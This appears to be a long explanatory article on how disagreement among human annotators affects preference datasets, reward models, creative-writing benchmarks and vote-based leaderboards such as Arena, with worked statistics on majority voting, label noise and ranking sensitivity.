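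The filtered data did produce good reward models. A model trained on HelpSteer2, which has only about 10,000 pairs, scored 92.0% on RewardBench and ranked first in June 2024. RewardBench tests whether reward models prefer the better of two responses. However, the HelpSteer2 paper does not compare this model with one trained on the excluded annotations, and most RewardBench categories, such as safety and reasoning, have fairly clear answers.

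*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 3,725 preference pairs covering text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three doctoral students in computer science, all co-authors, wrote a criterion for each comparison and then judged which response met it better. They discarded 23% of samples because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because they could not reach a consensus. The paper reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701.

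Dropping contested pairs is easier to defend here than in HelpSteer2 because the questions are narrower. Annotators are asked, for example, which image is closer to the user's description, not which is better, so persistent disagreement may mean that the criterion was badly written. But Jin and colleagues built the benchmark partly because ordinary preference data fails to capture the diversity of personal preferences, and the filter keeps only comparisons on which three people with similar training agreed.

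### What does a benchmark of agreed taste measure?

Creative writing is a harder case because the test is about differences in taste. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, which has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts from eight genres, including poetry, fiction and advertising. The benchmark tests whether reward models can recognize creativity, style and emotional effect when both texts are free of factual and grammatical errors.

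Twenty language models wrote five responses to each prompt. An automated screen removed about 15% of the responses for objective faults. Annotators scored the rest from 0 (elementary) to 3 (creative and fit for publication). The team kept a pair of responses only if at least two of three annotators favored the same response and the scores differed by at least one point.

These rules are less strict than they sound. If three annotators gave every text a random score from 0 to 3, about 35% of pairs would still pass both rules, assuming the gap refers to average scores. With 100 responses per prompt, the team also had thousands of possible pairs to choose from. Part of the gap in some selected pairs may therefore be due to chance, in which case new readers would agree with the labels less often than the scores suggest.

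The annotators' training also shaped which preferences remained after filtering. Four people judged the English texts and seven the Chinese ones. Each completed eight hours of training, which included practice on 50 examples with consensus scores and group discussion of disagreements. The scoring guide treats predictable structure as a weakness and gives a subheading at the start of every paragraph as an example of writing that deserves a 1, so a reader who likes subheadings would disagree with the guide.

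The benchmark therefore selects texts that differ clearly by a standard its annotators learned together. Testing models against such a standard is reasonable, much as a writing competition needs judges with shared criteria, but it doesn't test whether a model can predict what a particular reader will enjoy.

Ying and colleagues tested four standard reward models, which output only a score. Averaged over English and Chinese, these models preferred the chosen text 52.7% of the time, barely above chance. Three generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before they choose, averaged about 65%. The best of them, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. Fourteen language models prompted to act as judges averaged 53.9%.

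Several details call for caution:

- Two English rows in the results table are almost identical. AceMath-7B, a model for mathematics, and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, a general model nearly four times its size, have the same score in seven of eight genres and differ by one point in the eighth. At least one row is probably a copying error. Without either row, the average for standard models rises from 52.7% to 54.7%, so the overall finding survives.
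- Ying and colleagues describe the standard models as indistinguishable from chance. But one of them, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 62.6% on the 1,200 English pairs, which is far more than luck would explain.
- The paired texts are supposed to match in length. If they matched closely, the lengths of chosen and rejected texts would vary by about the same amount. In English, the standard deviation was 1,802 for chosen texts and 593 for rejected ones.

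The 81.8% score is itself in doubt. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the same model on the same benchmark and reports 59.8%. That is below the original score in either language, so a different mix of English and Chinese can't explain the gap. The paper's own model scored 63.2%, the highest in its comparison.

From these results, Ying and colleagues conclude that current training methods mainly teach reward models to detect objective errors rather than recognize subjective quality. The low scores show that standard reward models have not learned the benchmark's standard of good writing. They are weaker evidence about subjective preference in general, because the benchmark left out the pairs on which its annotators' tastes differed. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses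 263 of the labeled pairs as its test of creative writing.

### A filter that improved the labels

Agreement filters can also improve preference data. The best evidence comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Language models had written the prompts or responses in over 99% of the pairs and supplied many of the labels.

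Their filter compares each label with the choices of reward models, not with other votes on the same pair. A small team of annotators first checked part of the data using search engines and language models. The researchers trained one reward model, the "gold" model, only on these human-checked pairs, and another on labels from language models that were given similar human-checked examples. In the large-scale stage, a pair could pass if its label agreed with the gold model and with either the second reward model or a group of LLM judges. The researchers also tried reversing the labels of pairs that failed.

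To test the filter, they asked people to judge random samples of the kept and reversed pairs.

| Reward models used as the filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two earlier public models together | 71% | 60% |
| Model trained on guided LLM labels | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Both new models | 86% | 92% |

The last row means that people rejected the original label on 92% of the reversed pairs, so most of those labels were wrong by human standards. The filter also helped training. In an early version of the project, reward models trained on eight rounds of unfiltered data averaged 72.2 on a set of benchmarks. Filtering the data raised the average to 79.0, and adding the reversed pairs raised it to 83.0. A filter without human guidance reached only 74.2, so the improvement came largely from comparing labels with careful human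 judgments, and agreement between models was not enough.

Contradictory labels may also harm reward models. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to learn superficial cues such as text format. They give no figures and describe the finding as under-studied.

The success does not carry over easily to open-ended prompts. The researchers estimate that about 75% of the pairs have an objective answer. Requests for information and programming tasks make up 73% of the data, and creative writing only 4.1%. Annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide. Even with the full procedure, labels matched the human-checked ones on 93% of objective pairs but 84% of subjective ones. Liu and colleagues suspect that their models score well partly because benchmark pairs tend to have unusually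 clear winners.

However, a filter can keep hard comparisons as well as easy ones. *PADMÉ* (2026), a paper on testing automatic evaluators of AI agents, used LLM judges to filter 150 pairs. Three people had also judged each pair and said whether they were guessing, leaning or certain. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three were certain and 0.270 on the other 109. The filter raised agreement on the labels, but people were not significantly more confident about the pairs it kept. With 150 pairs, the test could have missed a modest difference.

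### Should benchmarks drop contested prompts?

Zhang and colleagues treat disagreement as a difference in what people want, but they still argue for removing contested items from benchmarks of general capability, many of which use an LLM judge to compare models' responses. On MultiPref, such a judge picked a winner about as often when people disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). A model can therefore lose points for a defensible policy, such as refusing whenever some users would want a refusal, or asking what an ambiguous request means.

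To see whether this happens in an existing benchmark, the researchers examined WildBench, which takes its prompts from real conversations with chatbots. They used a reward model that predicts how likely annotators are to give a response each score from 1 to 5, and scored a response as divisive if both a 1 and a 5 were likely. They averaged these divisiveness scores over responses from five leading models and read the 50 prompts with the highest averages, the top 5%.

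On 21 of the 50 prompts, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying response every time. Another eight prompts were underspecified. On six of these, a model asked the user for clarification, and that model lost in five of the six.

The result supports the concern about unfair scoring, though the numbers are small. It is weaker evidence of how well the method finds such prompts. Roughly 20 of the 50 had neither problem, and the researchers did not read a sample of lower-ranked prompts to see how often the same problems occur there. The reward model also predicted disagreement only roughly. On HelpSteer2, given one pair that strongly divided annotators and one on which they agreed, it would rank the divisive pair higher about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

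Removing such prompts makes sense if a benchmark is meant to measure what a model can do. If a model refuses to design a game about overthrowing a government, we learn little about its ability to design games. Removing these prompts makes less sense if readers use the score to predict which model people will like. Suppose people agree on 60% of prompts, and model A wins 70% of those, while people split evenly on the other 40%. A's win rate would be 70% on the filtered benchmark, but users would prefer it only 62% of the time across all prompts.

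Filtering can also change which kinds of request a benchmark tests. If it removes mostly creative writing, advice and sensitive questions, a model can handle them badly without lowering its score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that benchmark authors examine divisive prompts before removing them. Authors could also report what they removed. *BenchPreS* (2026), which tests whether chatbots apply a user's stored preferences in the right situations, does this in a few sentences. It reports that its three annotators agreed on 94.3% of items and that the other 5.7% were mostly borderline cases, in which a preference might or might not suit a formal message.

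## Can a vote on an open-ended prompt serve as ground truth?

A filter that removes dissenting votes assumes that the majority is right, and so does a benchmark that scores models against the majority's choice. There is an old argument for this assumption:

1. One of the two responses is better.
2. Each voter is more likely than not to recognize it.
3. Voters make their mistakes independently of each other.
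4. So the more people vote, the more likely the majority is to choose the better response.

This is Condorcet's jury theorem, named after the French mathematician who published it in 1785. Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020) point out in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* that a similar idea underlies ensemble learning, in which a program combines many weak predictors into an accurate one.

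The table shows how often the majority is correct if all three premises hold, except in the last two rows, where the second premise fails.

| Chance that each voter is right | 3 voters | 25 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 65% | 85% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35% | 15% | 2% |

If 25 voters each independently have a 60% chance of choosing the better response, the majority will choose it about 85% of the time. If each voter's chance is 50%, adding voters doesn't help, and below 50% it makes the majority less reliable. Preference datasets often have only three to five votes per pair, so even when voters are independent and right more than half the time, the majority may be only slightly more reliable than a single voter.

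### When neither response is better

Suppose 60% of people prefer the long necklace answer and 40% prefer the short one. A majority vote of 25 people will still favor the long answer about 85% of the time. But that result shows only which answer is more popular, not which is better, and the people who prefer the short answer have made no mistake. Popularity also depends on who votes. A panel of hurried shoppers might reliably favor the short answer.

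People do see many prompts this way. Jiang and colleagues checked whether 100 of their prompts were open-ended by asking 86 people, with three judging each prompt. A majority of the three said yes for 89 of the prompts. In 81% of the judgments, people thought at least three different answers would be reasonable, and in 35%, more than 20. However, a prompt with 20 good answers also has bad ones, so the first premise can hold for one pair of responses to a prompt and fail for another.

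Popularity becomes ambiguous when there are more than two responses. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. But everyone prefers B to C, so B wins 70% of its comparisons overall and A wins only 60%. With equally many votes on each pair, the Bradley-Terry model gives B the highest score. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, in general, a chatbot trained to maximize such a score may not learn to give the response that a majority prefers to every alternative. This problem doesn't arise if people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

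### Mistakes that voters share

Voters may prefer the worse of two responses. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which both people and LLM judges shifted toward answers with fake references or rich formatting, whether or not the answers were correct. If fake references leave each voter with a 40% chance of choosing the better answer, a majority of 25 voters will choose the worse one about 85% of the time.

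Shared mistakes also violate the third premise. Suppose one response is better in every pair, but on a third of pairs the worse response is longer and the extra length misleads most voters. Voters are right 20% of the time on those pairs and 80% of the time on the rest, so they are right 60% of the time overall. A majority of 25 will then be right about 67% of the time instead of 85%, and even a million voters would do no better.

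Any two of these voters also choose the same response more often, 68% of the time compared with 52% for voters who each have an independent 60% chance of being right on every pair. A researcher who compared the two groups by agreement would prefer the group with the worse labels.

### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Voters who share a bias toward longer responses give reliable labels, but those labels are not a valid measure of quality. Two people with opposite tastes may never agree, yet each vote can be a valid report of what that person prefers. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* warns that researchers tend to infer validity from reliability, which is much easier to measure.

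Economists face a similar problem when they use surveys to estimate how much people value something without a market price, such as a clean river. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes the tests they use. The last column of the table applies these tests to preference votes.

| Property | Question about a survey | Question about preference votes |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Do people give the same answer again? | Do voters choose the same response again? |
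| Content validity | Is the description of the good and the decision clear and credible? | Do voters know what "better" means, and for whom? |
| Theoretical validity | Do answers change as economic theory predicts? | Does a response lose votes if someone adds an error to it? |
| Convergent validity | Do different measures of the same value agree? | Do people also give the winning response a higher rating? |
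| Criterion validity | Do stated values match real payments? | Do people go on to use the response they voted for? |

None of these tests requires different people to agree. The last one is hard to apply to paid annotation, because an annotator who compares answers to a stranger's question will never use either answer.

Developers usually validate an LLM judge by checking how often it matches human labels. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that a match proves little if the human judgments are not valid, and points out that researchers collect them with inconsistent definitions, methods and scales. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) found that predictors blind to the quality the labels are supposed to measure still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. A judge that matches 65% of labels may therefore have learned nothing about quality. The labels may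 still be valid, because superficial features such as length can correlate with real quality.

### What models learn from contested labels

Zhang and colleagues tested how reward models and an LLM judge handle pairs of responses that people disagree about. They trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and tested each on 500 unseen pairs. They trained some of the models only on aggregated labels, which can be the same for a 3–2 split as for a unanimous vote. The table shows the average reward margin for one of these models, which is the gap between its scores for the two responses. It also shows how often the LLM judge named a winner instead of a tie.

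| Annotators' votes | Reward margin, HelpSteer2 | Judge names a winner, HelpSteer2 | Judge names a winner, MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on a winner | 1.57 | 64.6% | 73.1% |
| Contested | 1.22 | 57.3% | 73.8% |
| Contested, with significant preferences on both sides | 1.34 | 65.0% | 76.0% |
| Mostly ties | 0.86 | 51.9% | 42.6% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reward models treat contested pairs much like agreed ones. This slightly overstates the result for the model in the table, whose average margin on contested pairs is about halfway between its averages for agreed ties and agreed winners. But the margin is larger when people on both sides feel strongly, so a small margin is a poor sign of sharp disagreement. Across all the models that output a single score, using small margins to identify sharply contested pairs worked slightly worse than guessing.

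Training on every annotator's vote did not solve the problem. A Bradley-Terry model trained on a 60–40 split should learn a reward gap of only 0.41, but each pair has only a few votes, so the model has to predict from the text which responses will divide people. On MultiPref, training on all votes lowered the model's average confidence in its choice from 79% to 67% on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, but also from 66% to 58% on pairs they agreed were tied. The model became less confident in general without learning which pairs were contested. A chatbot trained with such a model may get almost as much reward for matching one group's taste as for avoiding a response that everybody dislikes.

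The LLM judge's behavior is easier to defend, since a person asked to compare a contested pair would usually name a winner too. But one judge applies the same tastes to every prompt, so its verdicts are closer to one voter's opinions on many prompts than to a survey of many people. On contested MultiPref pairs where one response complied with a request and the other refused, the judge preferred compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. When both responses refused, one that suggested professional help won 77% of the time, while one that flatly stated it could not comply won 22%.

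### Do models do worse where people disagree?

With only three to five votes per pair, it is hard to tell an 80–20 split from a 60–40 one. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 judgments per item for Infinity-Chat, their dataset of open-ended prompts. For 50 of the prompts, 2,296 people rated 750 responses from 1 to 5 and compared 500 pairs, giving 31,250 judgments in total.

Jiang and colleagues then compared the average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and two LLM judges, each judge using two sets of criteria. A language model's score was based on the probability it assigned to the response. Even across all the ratings, correlations with human ratings were modest, averaging 0.33 for reward models and 0.31 for judges, and they were generally weaker on responses people disagreed about. They take this as evidence that models are less well calibrated to human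 judgments on contested responses.

Some of the drop would occur even if the models judged contested responses as well as any others. Correlations shrink when the range of scores narrows, just as height predicts weight less well among people who are all nearly the same height. For pairs of responses, the range narrows because of how Jiang and colleagues measured disagreement. They split ties equally between the two responses, so the most contested pairs are those with the most even votes, where the average human preference is close to zero.

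We can estimate how much this matters. If average preferences follow a bell curve around zero, keeping the 75% of pairs with the most even votes reduces their standard deviation to a fraction *u* of about 0.61. A correlation of *r* should then fall to about

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

The table compares this estimate with the published correlations for one example of each kind of model.

| Source of the score | All 500 pairs | 375 most contested pairs | Expected from the narrower range alone |
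|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (language model) | 0.431 | 0.283 | 0.28 |
| Tulu-3-8B (reward model) | 0.404 | 0.220 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o (LLM judge, overall quality) | 0.239 | 0.035 | 0.15 |

The narrower range would account for the whole drop for the language model, about four-fifths of it for the reward model, and a little under half for the judge. These estimates are rough, and with 375 pairs, each correlation is uncertain by about ±0.1. Two other things would lower the correlations further, even if the models were no worse at judging contested pairs. When opinion is close to even, 25 votes often fail to identify the more popular response. GPT-4o also scored responses from 1 to 5, a scale too coarse to separate many similar responses.

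Range also affects the results for ratings of single responses. When Jiang and colleagues selected the 40% of responses with the most similar ratings across all prompts, the reward models' average correlation fell from 0.330 to 0.096. When they selected similar responses within each prompt, which left the differences between prompts intact, it fell only to 0.300. The results also depend on how disagreement is measured. When it is measured as the share of people who did not choose the most common rating, the reward models' correlation on contested responses stayed between 0.32 and 0.38.

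Infinity-Chat is good evidence that current measures of quality only loosely match people's judgments of open-ended responses, but weaker evidence that disagreement itself makes the match worse.

### What happens when labels are wrong?

Wu tested how much bad labels damage reward models. He trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) as reward models on 160,800 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset, swapping the winner and loser in up to half of the pairs.

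When Wu swapped 10% of the labels, DeBERTa's accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points, and it was still above 61% with 30% swapped. The reward margin was much more sensitive, halving with 16% of labels swapped for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. A developer who monitored only accuracy could easily miss the smaller margin.

Random label errors can shrink the margin between two responses without changing which one wins. Suppose 90% of people prefer response A, which gives it a Bradley-Terry lead of 2.20. Randomly swapping 20% of the labels still leaves A with 74% of the votes, but reduces its lead to 1.05. A smaller margin can therefore be appropriate when labels are less certain, and doesn't necessarily mean the ranking is worse.

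But DeBERTa reversed its preference on 11% of test pairs when 10% of labels were swapped, and on 20% when 30% were swapped. Most of these reversals must have canceled out, with some pairs going from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. The models also relied more on length, whose correlation with the reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped.

Errors on close pairs did the most harm. Wu reversed the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest margins or the 30% with the smallest. Reversing the close labels nearly destroyed the signal, changing DeBERTa's preference on 40% of test pairs. Reversing the clear ones changed it on 23% and left the signal largely intact. The result is worrying because voters are most likely to be inconsistent on close pairs. However, the test is harsher than real voting because it reversed every close label, while people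 voting at random would reverse only about half.

To see the effect on a chatbot's answers, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and had every reward model choose among them. With half the labels swapped, the chosen responses were no better than random ones, as expected from labels that carry no information. The corrupted models still gave their chosen responses higher scores when they had more to choose from, because the highest of 64 scores usually exceeds the highest of two. A rising reward is therefore not evidence of better answers.

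All these comparisons treat the original labels as correct. The reward model that assessed the chosen responses was trained on those labels, and accuracy measured agreement with labels from the same dataset. But Wu's 50 human participants agreed with the dataset's labels 56% of the time. The experiment shows what happens when a reward model moves away from its original labels, but it doesn't measure how far those labels were from the truth.

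### What votes are good evidence for

A vote is direct evidence of what one person chose on one occasion. Enough votes from a representative sample are also good evidence of what the population prefers, even if the preference has no further justification. But they don't establish which response is best, just as an election result doesn't establish which candidate would govern best.

Votes can also identify the better response under the right conditions. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that many votes reflect real preferences, but they consider the usual approach a reasonable approximation when annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, their attitudes are stable, and the task captures those attitudes without distortion. They also point out that large datasets average out only random errors, not errors that depend on wording or context.

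Even in creative writing, a crowd's preferences can be fairly predictable. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used stories from a Reddit forum where people respond to writing prompts and readers upvote the responses they like. Reward models trained on 43,827 pairs of stories predicted the more popular of two new stories 78% of the time. The best LLM judge without such training reached 73%. If popularity were arbitrary, no model could have done much better than 50%.

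The researchers first had to remove influences other than taste. They dropped pairs with similar numbers of upvotes and kept only those in which the more popular story was posted later, so that its lead couldn't come from having had more time to collect upvotes. The preferred story was still the longer one in 65% of pairs, so they removed pairs until length favored neither side. A small model trained without this last step chose the longer story in most cases. Whether that was a mistake depends on what the labels are for. A forum predicting upvotes should take length into account, but a developer who wants better stories may not want longer ones.

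The 78% therefore applies to pairs with a clear favorite among the forum's readers. Unlike the annotators for WritingPreferenceBench, those readers had no shared training in what to reward. They had, however, chosen to join a forum for this kind of story, so their upvotes are good evidence of what such readers like but weaker evidence of what other people would like.

A small sample also gives an imprecise estimate. If 25 randomly chosen people split 15–10, the share of the population that prefers the response with 15 votes could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 79%. Estimating that share to within three percentage points takes about 1,000 votes on the same pair.

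More votes do not correct for an unrepresentative pool of annotators. Infinity-Chat's annotators all had to have English as their first language, and about 73% were American or British. A million votes from that pool would measure its preferences very precisely, but would not show whether people in India or Brazil prefer the other response.

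## Does a leaderboard built on such votes still rank models correctly?

A leaderboard can rank models correctly even if voters often disagree about individual pairs of responses. To place model A above model B, an analyst only needs a good estimate of how often A wins overall. Disagreement that favors neither model cancels out over many votes.

*An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems* (Lee, Lim and Sedoc, 2020) compared ten pre-ChatGPT chatbots in pairs. For most pairs, three online workers judged the responses to each of 200 prompts, giving 600 votes per pair. Fleiss' kappa was only 0.1 to 0.5, yet two systems, Blender and DialoGPT, generally beat the others by statistically significant margins.

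With 600 independent votes, the margin of error on a win rate is about four percentage points. Higher agreement would widen it. If the three workers on each comparison always agreed, they would tell us no more about the models than one worker does, and the margin would be about seven points.

The exact order was less reliable. On one set of prompts, Blender came first when Lee and colleagues counted how many rivals each system beat, but fifth under the Bradley-Terry model. Its only loss there was by 2% to ConvAI2, a basic system that beat no other system. In 54 cases, workers preferred a ConvAI2 response that the researchers considered clearly worse, and all 54 came from seven of the study's roughly 1,000 workers. The researchers suspected random guessing but could not rule out chance, and in either case a few workers can decide a close comparison.

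### How open-ended prompts shrink a lead

Suppose model A wins a share *w* of votes on prompts with a clear standard, and voters split evenly on the remaining share *q* of prompts. A's overall win rate is

(1 − q)w + q/2

If 60% of prompts split voters evenly and model A wins 75% of votes on the remaining, clear prompts, its overall win rate is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.60. Arena reports scores on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. A's lead falls from 191 points on the clear prompts alone to 70 on all prompts.

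| Share of prompts that split voters evenly | A's overall win rate | Elo lead | Votes needed to show that A is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 191 | about 30 |
| 30% | 67.5% | 127 | about 60 |
| 60% | 60% | 70 | about 190 |
| 90% | 52.5% | 17 | about 3,100 |

The last column assumes direct comparisons between the two models and a test with 5% significance and 80% power. The number of votes needed is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − *q*)², so at *q* = 60% the analyst needs about six times as many as with no such prompts. But A stays ahead at every value of *q* below 100%, and the order of a whole leaderboard stays the same as long as all the models are compared on the same mix of prompts.

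LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* gives a possible real case from December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 trailed Grok 4.1 by 1460 to 1465 on general prompts but led by 1545 to 1440 on "expert" prompts. Expert prompts make up 5.5% of the total, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. If voters had split evenly on the rest, Opus's 105-point lead would have shrunk to about six points overall, not far from the five-point deficit it actually had. However, LMArena chose this pair from 139 models because the contrast was striking, and people who write expert prompts may have different tastes from other visitors.

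A ranking can be correct even when leads are small and voters often disagree. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analyzed 89,193 decisive Arena votes on 52 models and objected that most of the votes cancel out, since a vote for A over B offsets a vote for B over A. They put the share at nearly two-thirds in the abstract and at 72% in the text. But 72% of votes would also cancel if one model won 64% of its votes against another, because 36 votes in every 100 would offset another 36. In the example above, 80% of votes would cancel and A would still rightly rank first.

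They also report that the top 50 models on Arena span about 50 points, and call them statistically indistinguishable. They give the leader a 53% chance of beating the fiftieth model, although a 50-point gap on the Elo scale corresponds to 57%. Even a true win rate of 53% can be distinguished from 50% with about 2,200 direct votes between the two models.

### When voters lean toward a style

More votes won't correct the ranking if voters on open-ended prompts favor one model's style. Suppose 60% of prompts are open-ended. Model A still wins 75% of votes on the clear prompts, but model B writes longer answers and wins 70% of votes on the open-ended ones. A's overall win rate is then 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.48, so B ranks first, and extra votes only make that result more certain. B overtakes A whenever it wins more than two-thirds of the open-ended votes. If 80% of prompts were open-ended,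 B would need just over 56%.

B really is more popular on this mix of prompts, but not necessarily more accurate.

Arena has tried to separate style from substance since August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley-Terry formula. With length as the only style feature, it becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B + γz)))

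Here *z* is the difference between the two responses' lengths divided by their sum. For responses of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words), *z* is 0.02, while for responses of 20 and 40 tokens it is 0.33. The regression estimates γ, the effect of length on votes, together with the models' scores. Li and colleagues included similar terms for headers, bold text and lists, and found that length mattered most.

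The correction moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of the time and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B. Newer models also seemed more emotionally expressive, and Arena later introduced a similar control for sentiment.

Li and colleagues point out that their analysis is observational. A response that explains its reasoning may be both longer and better, so correcting for length can take away credit the model deserves. The formula also uses one γ for all prompts. If length sways voters strongly on open-ended prompts and barely on clear ones, an average value corrects too little on the open-ended prompts and too much on the clear ones.

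Developers can also tune a model to win votes. In April 2025, Arena stated that a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on its site had been customized "to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (Willison, 2025). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said in an interview quoted by Willison that the released version ranked lower because it lacked this tuning. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues more generally that private testing, selective reporting and unequal access to Arena's data let some developers overfit to the leaderboard.

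### How easily do close ranks change?

Zhao and colleagues used about 55,000 Arena votes covering 64 models to test how careless votes affect rankings. They treated the original ranking as correct, gave a share of the votes random labels, and recalculated the ranks of three models.

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
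| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

When 10% of labels were randomized, one model rose five places, another fell five and the third did not move. The original table's caption calls these votes "arbitrary", but because the labels were random, the simulation models people who click without reading. Sincere votes on open-ended prompts would have the same effect only if voters split evenly.

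Random labels shrink every model's lead by the same proportion, as in the dilution formula with *q* = 0.1, so they don't favor any model. The changes in rank must therefore come mostly from luck, and more votes would reduce them. The three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the comparisons, an average of at most about 1,800 per model. In the middle of a list of 64, a shift of a few points may move a model several places.

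Votes that all favor one model do more damage. When Zhao and colleagues simulated 10% adversarial votes for each of three test models, all three rose in the rankings, and Llama-2-13b-chat climbed from 39th to 28th.

The top ranks can depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. On Chatbot Arena, removing two of the 57,477 votes was enough. The top two models were both versions of GPT-4, and the two votes were losses by the second-placed version to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a large effect because, under Bradley-Terry, a loss pulls a language model's score down in proportion to the chance it had of winning.

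This was a search for the worst case, and removing two votes at random would almost never matter. The result mainly shows that the top two models were nearly tied. In the same study, removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team, so a ranking can be sensitive to a few results even when those results aren't a matter of taste.

By contrast, Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes to change the leader on MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. They attribute the difference to the questions and the judges. But they also found that sensitivity depends on the gaps between scores, and MT-bench compares only six models, so larger gaps may explain much of the difference.

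Luck also inflates the leader's score, since the model that comes first among close rivals is more likely than the others to have been lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated that this effect added between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points to the top model's score on 14 benchmarks. The same selection effect applies to votes. When open-ended prompts narrow the real differences between models, luck has more influence on which one comes first.

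### What does a tie mean?

Zhao and colleagues value votes on open-ended prompts because an even split shows that two models are evenly matched. A study of ties casts some doubt on a related assumption.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, replayed about 160,000 battles from three Arena datasets in order. They used four rating systems that adjust two models' scores after each vote, and predicted every outcome before adjusting the scores. Voters called a tie in 30% to 40% of battles. A tie normally moves the two scores closer together, but predictions improved by about 1% to 3% in relative terms when the researchers skipped the adjustments after ties. For Bradley-Terry scores on search tasks, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of adjustments at random made no real difference.

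To find out when ties occur, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' scores mattered little, with ties only 4% to 11% less likely in the tenth of battles where the gap was largest.

A tie therefore seems to reflect the prompt at least as much as the models. Almost any two models will tie on a simple addition problem, however different their abilities. This is only indirect evidence against Zhao and colleagues, because their argument is about open-ended prompts. Voters were more likely than usual to choose a winner on the most subjective prompts, so if two models are evenly matched there, it will show up mostly as split votes rather than ties.

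Counting a tie as half a win for each model pulls win rates toward 50%, as an evenly split prompt does. If A wins 75% of decided battles and 35% of all battles are ties, its win rate becomes 66%. As with contested prompts in benchmarks, the decision to count ties depends on whether the score is meant to reflect everyday use or capability. The improvement Tang and colleagues found may not carry over to Arena's current rankings, which are fitted to all the votes at once instead of adjusted one battle at a time.

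### How Arena handles votes now

Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before it joins the leaderboard. With 1,000 votes, the margin of error is about 21 Elo points, even if the opponents are evenly matched and their strength is known exactly. Arena therefore shows a "rank spread" beside each rank, which gives the best and worst ranks the model could hold given all the models' confidence intervals.

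Some models also have far more votes than others. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a study in which Bradley-Terry rankings could be accurate only when every model had an equal number of comparisons. Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to pairings that appear often. This doesn't add votes for models that have few, and Arena acknowledges that it widens the confidence intervals.

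Arena also removes some votes before calculating scores:

- It keeps only a limited number of votes on the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes.
- It drops conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering, which account for less than 4%.
- Since September 2025, it has removed votes from users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns", whose votes it describes as arbitrary and not based on the quality of the responses.

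Arena does not explain in the changelog how the third filter identifies these users, so it may have the same weaknesses as an agreement filter. When Arena began applying its filters more consistently in January 2026, it reported minimal changes in the rankings, though models with few votes could see larger changes in score.

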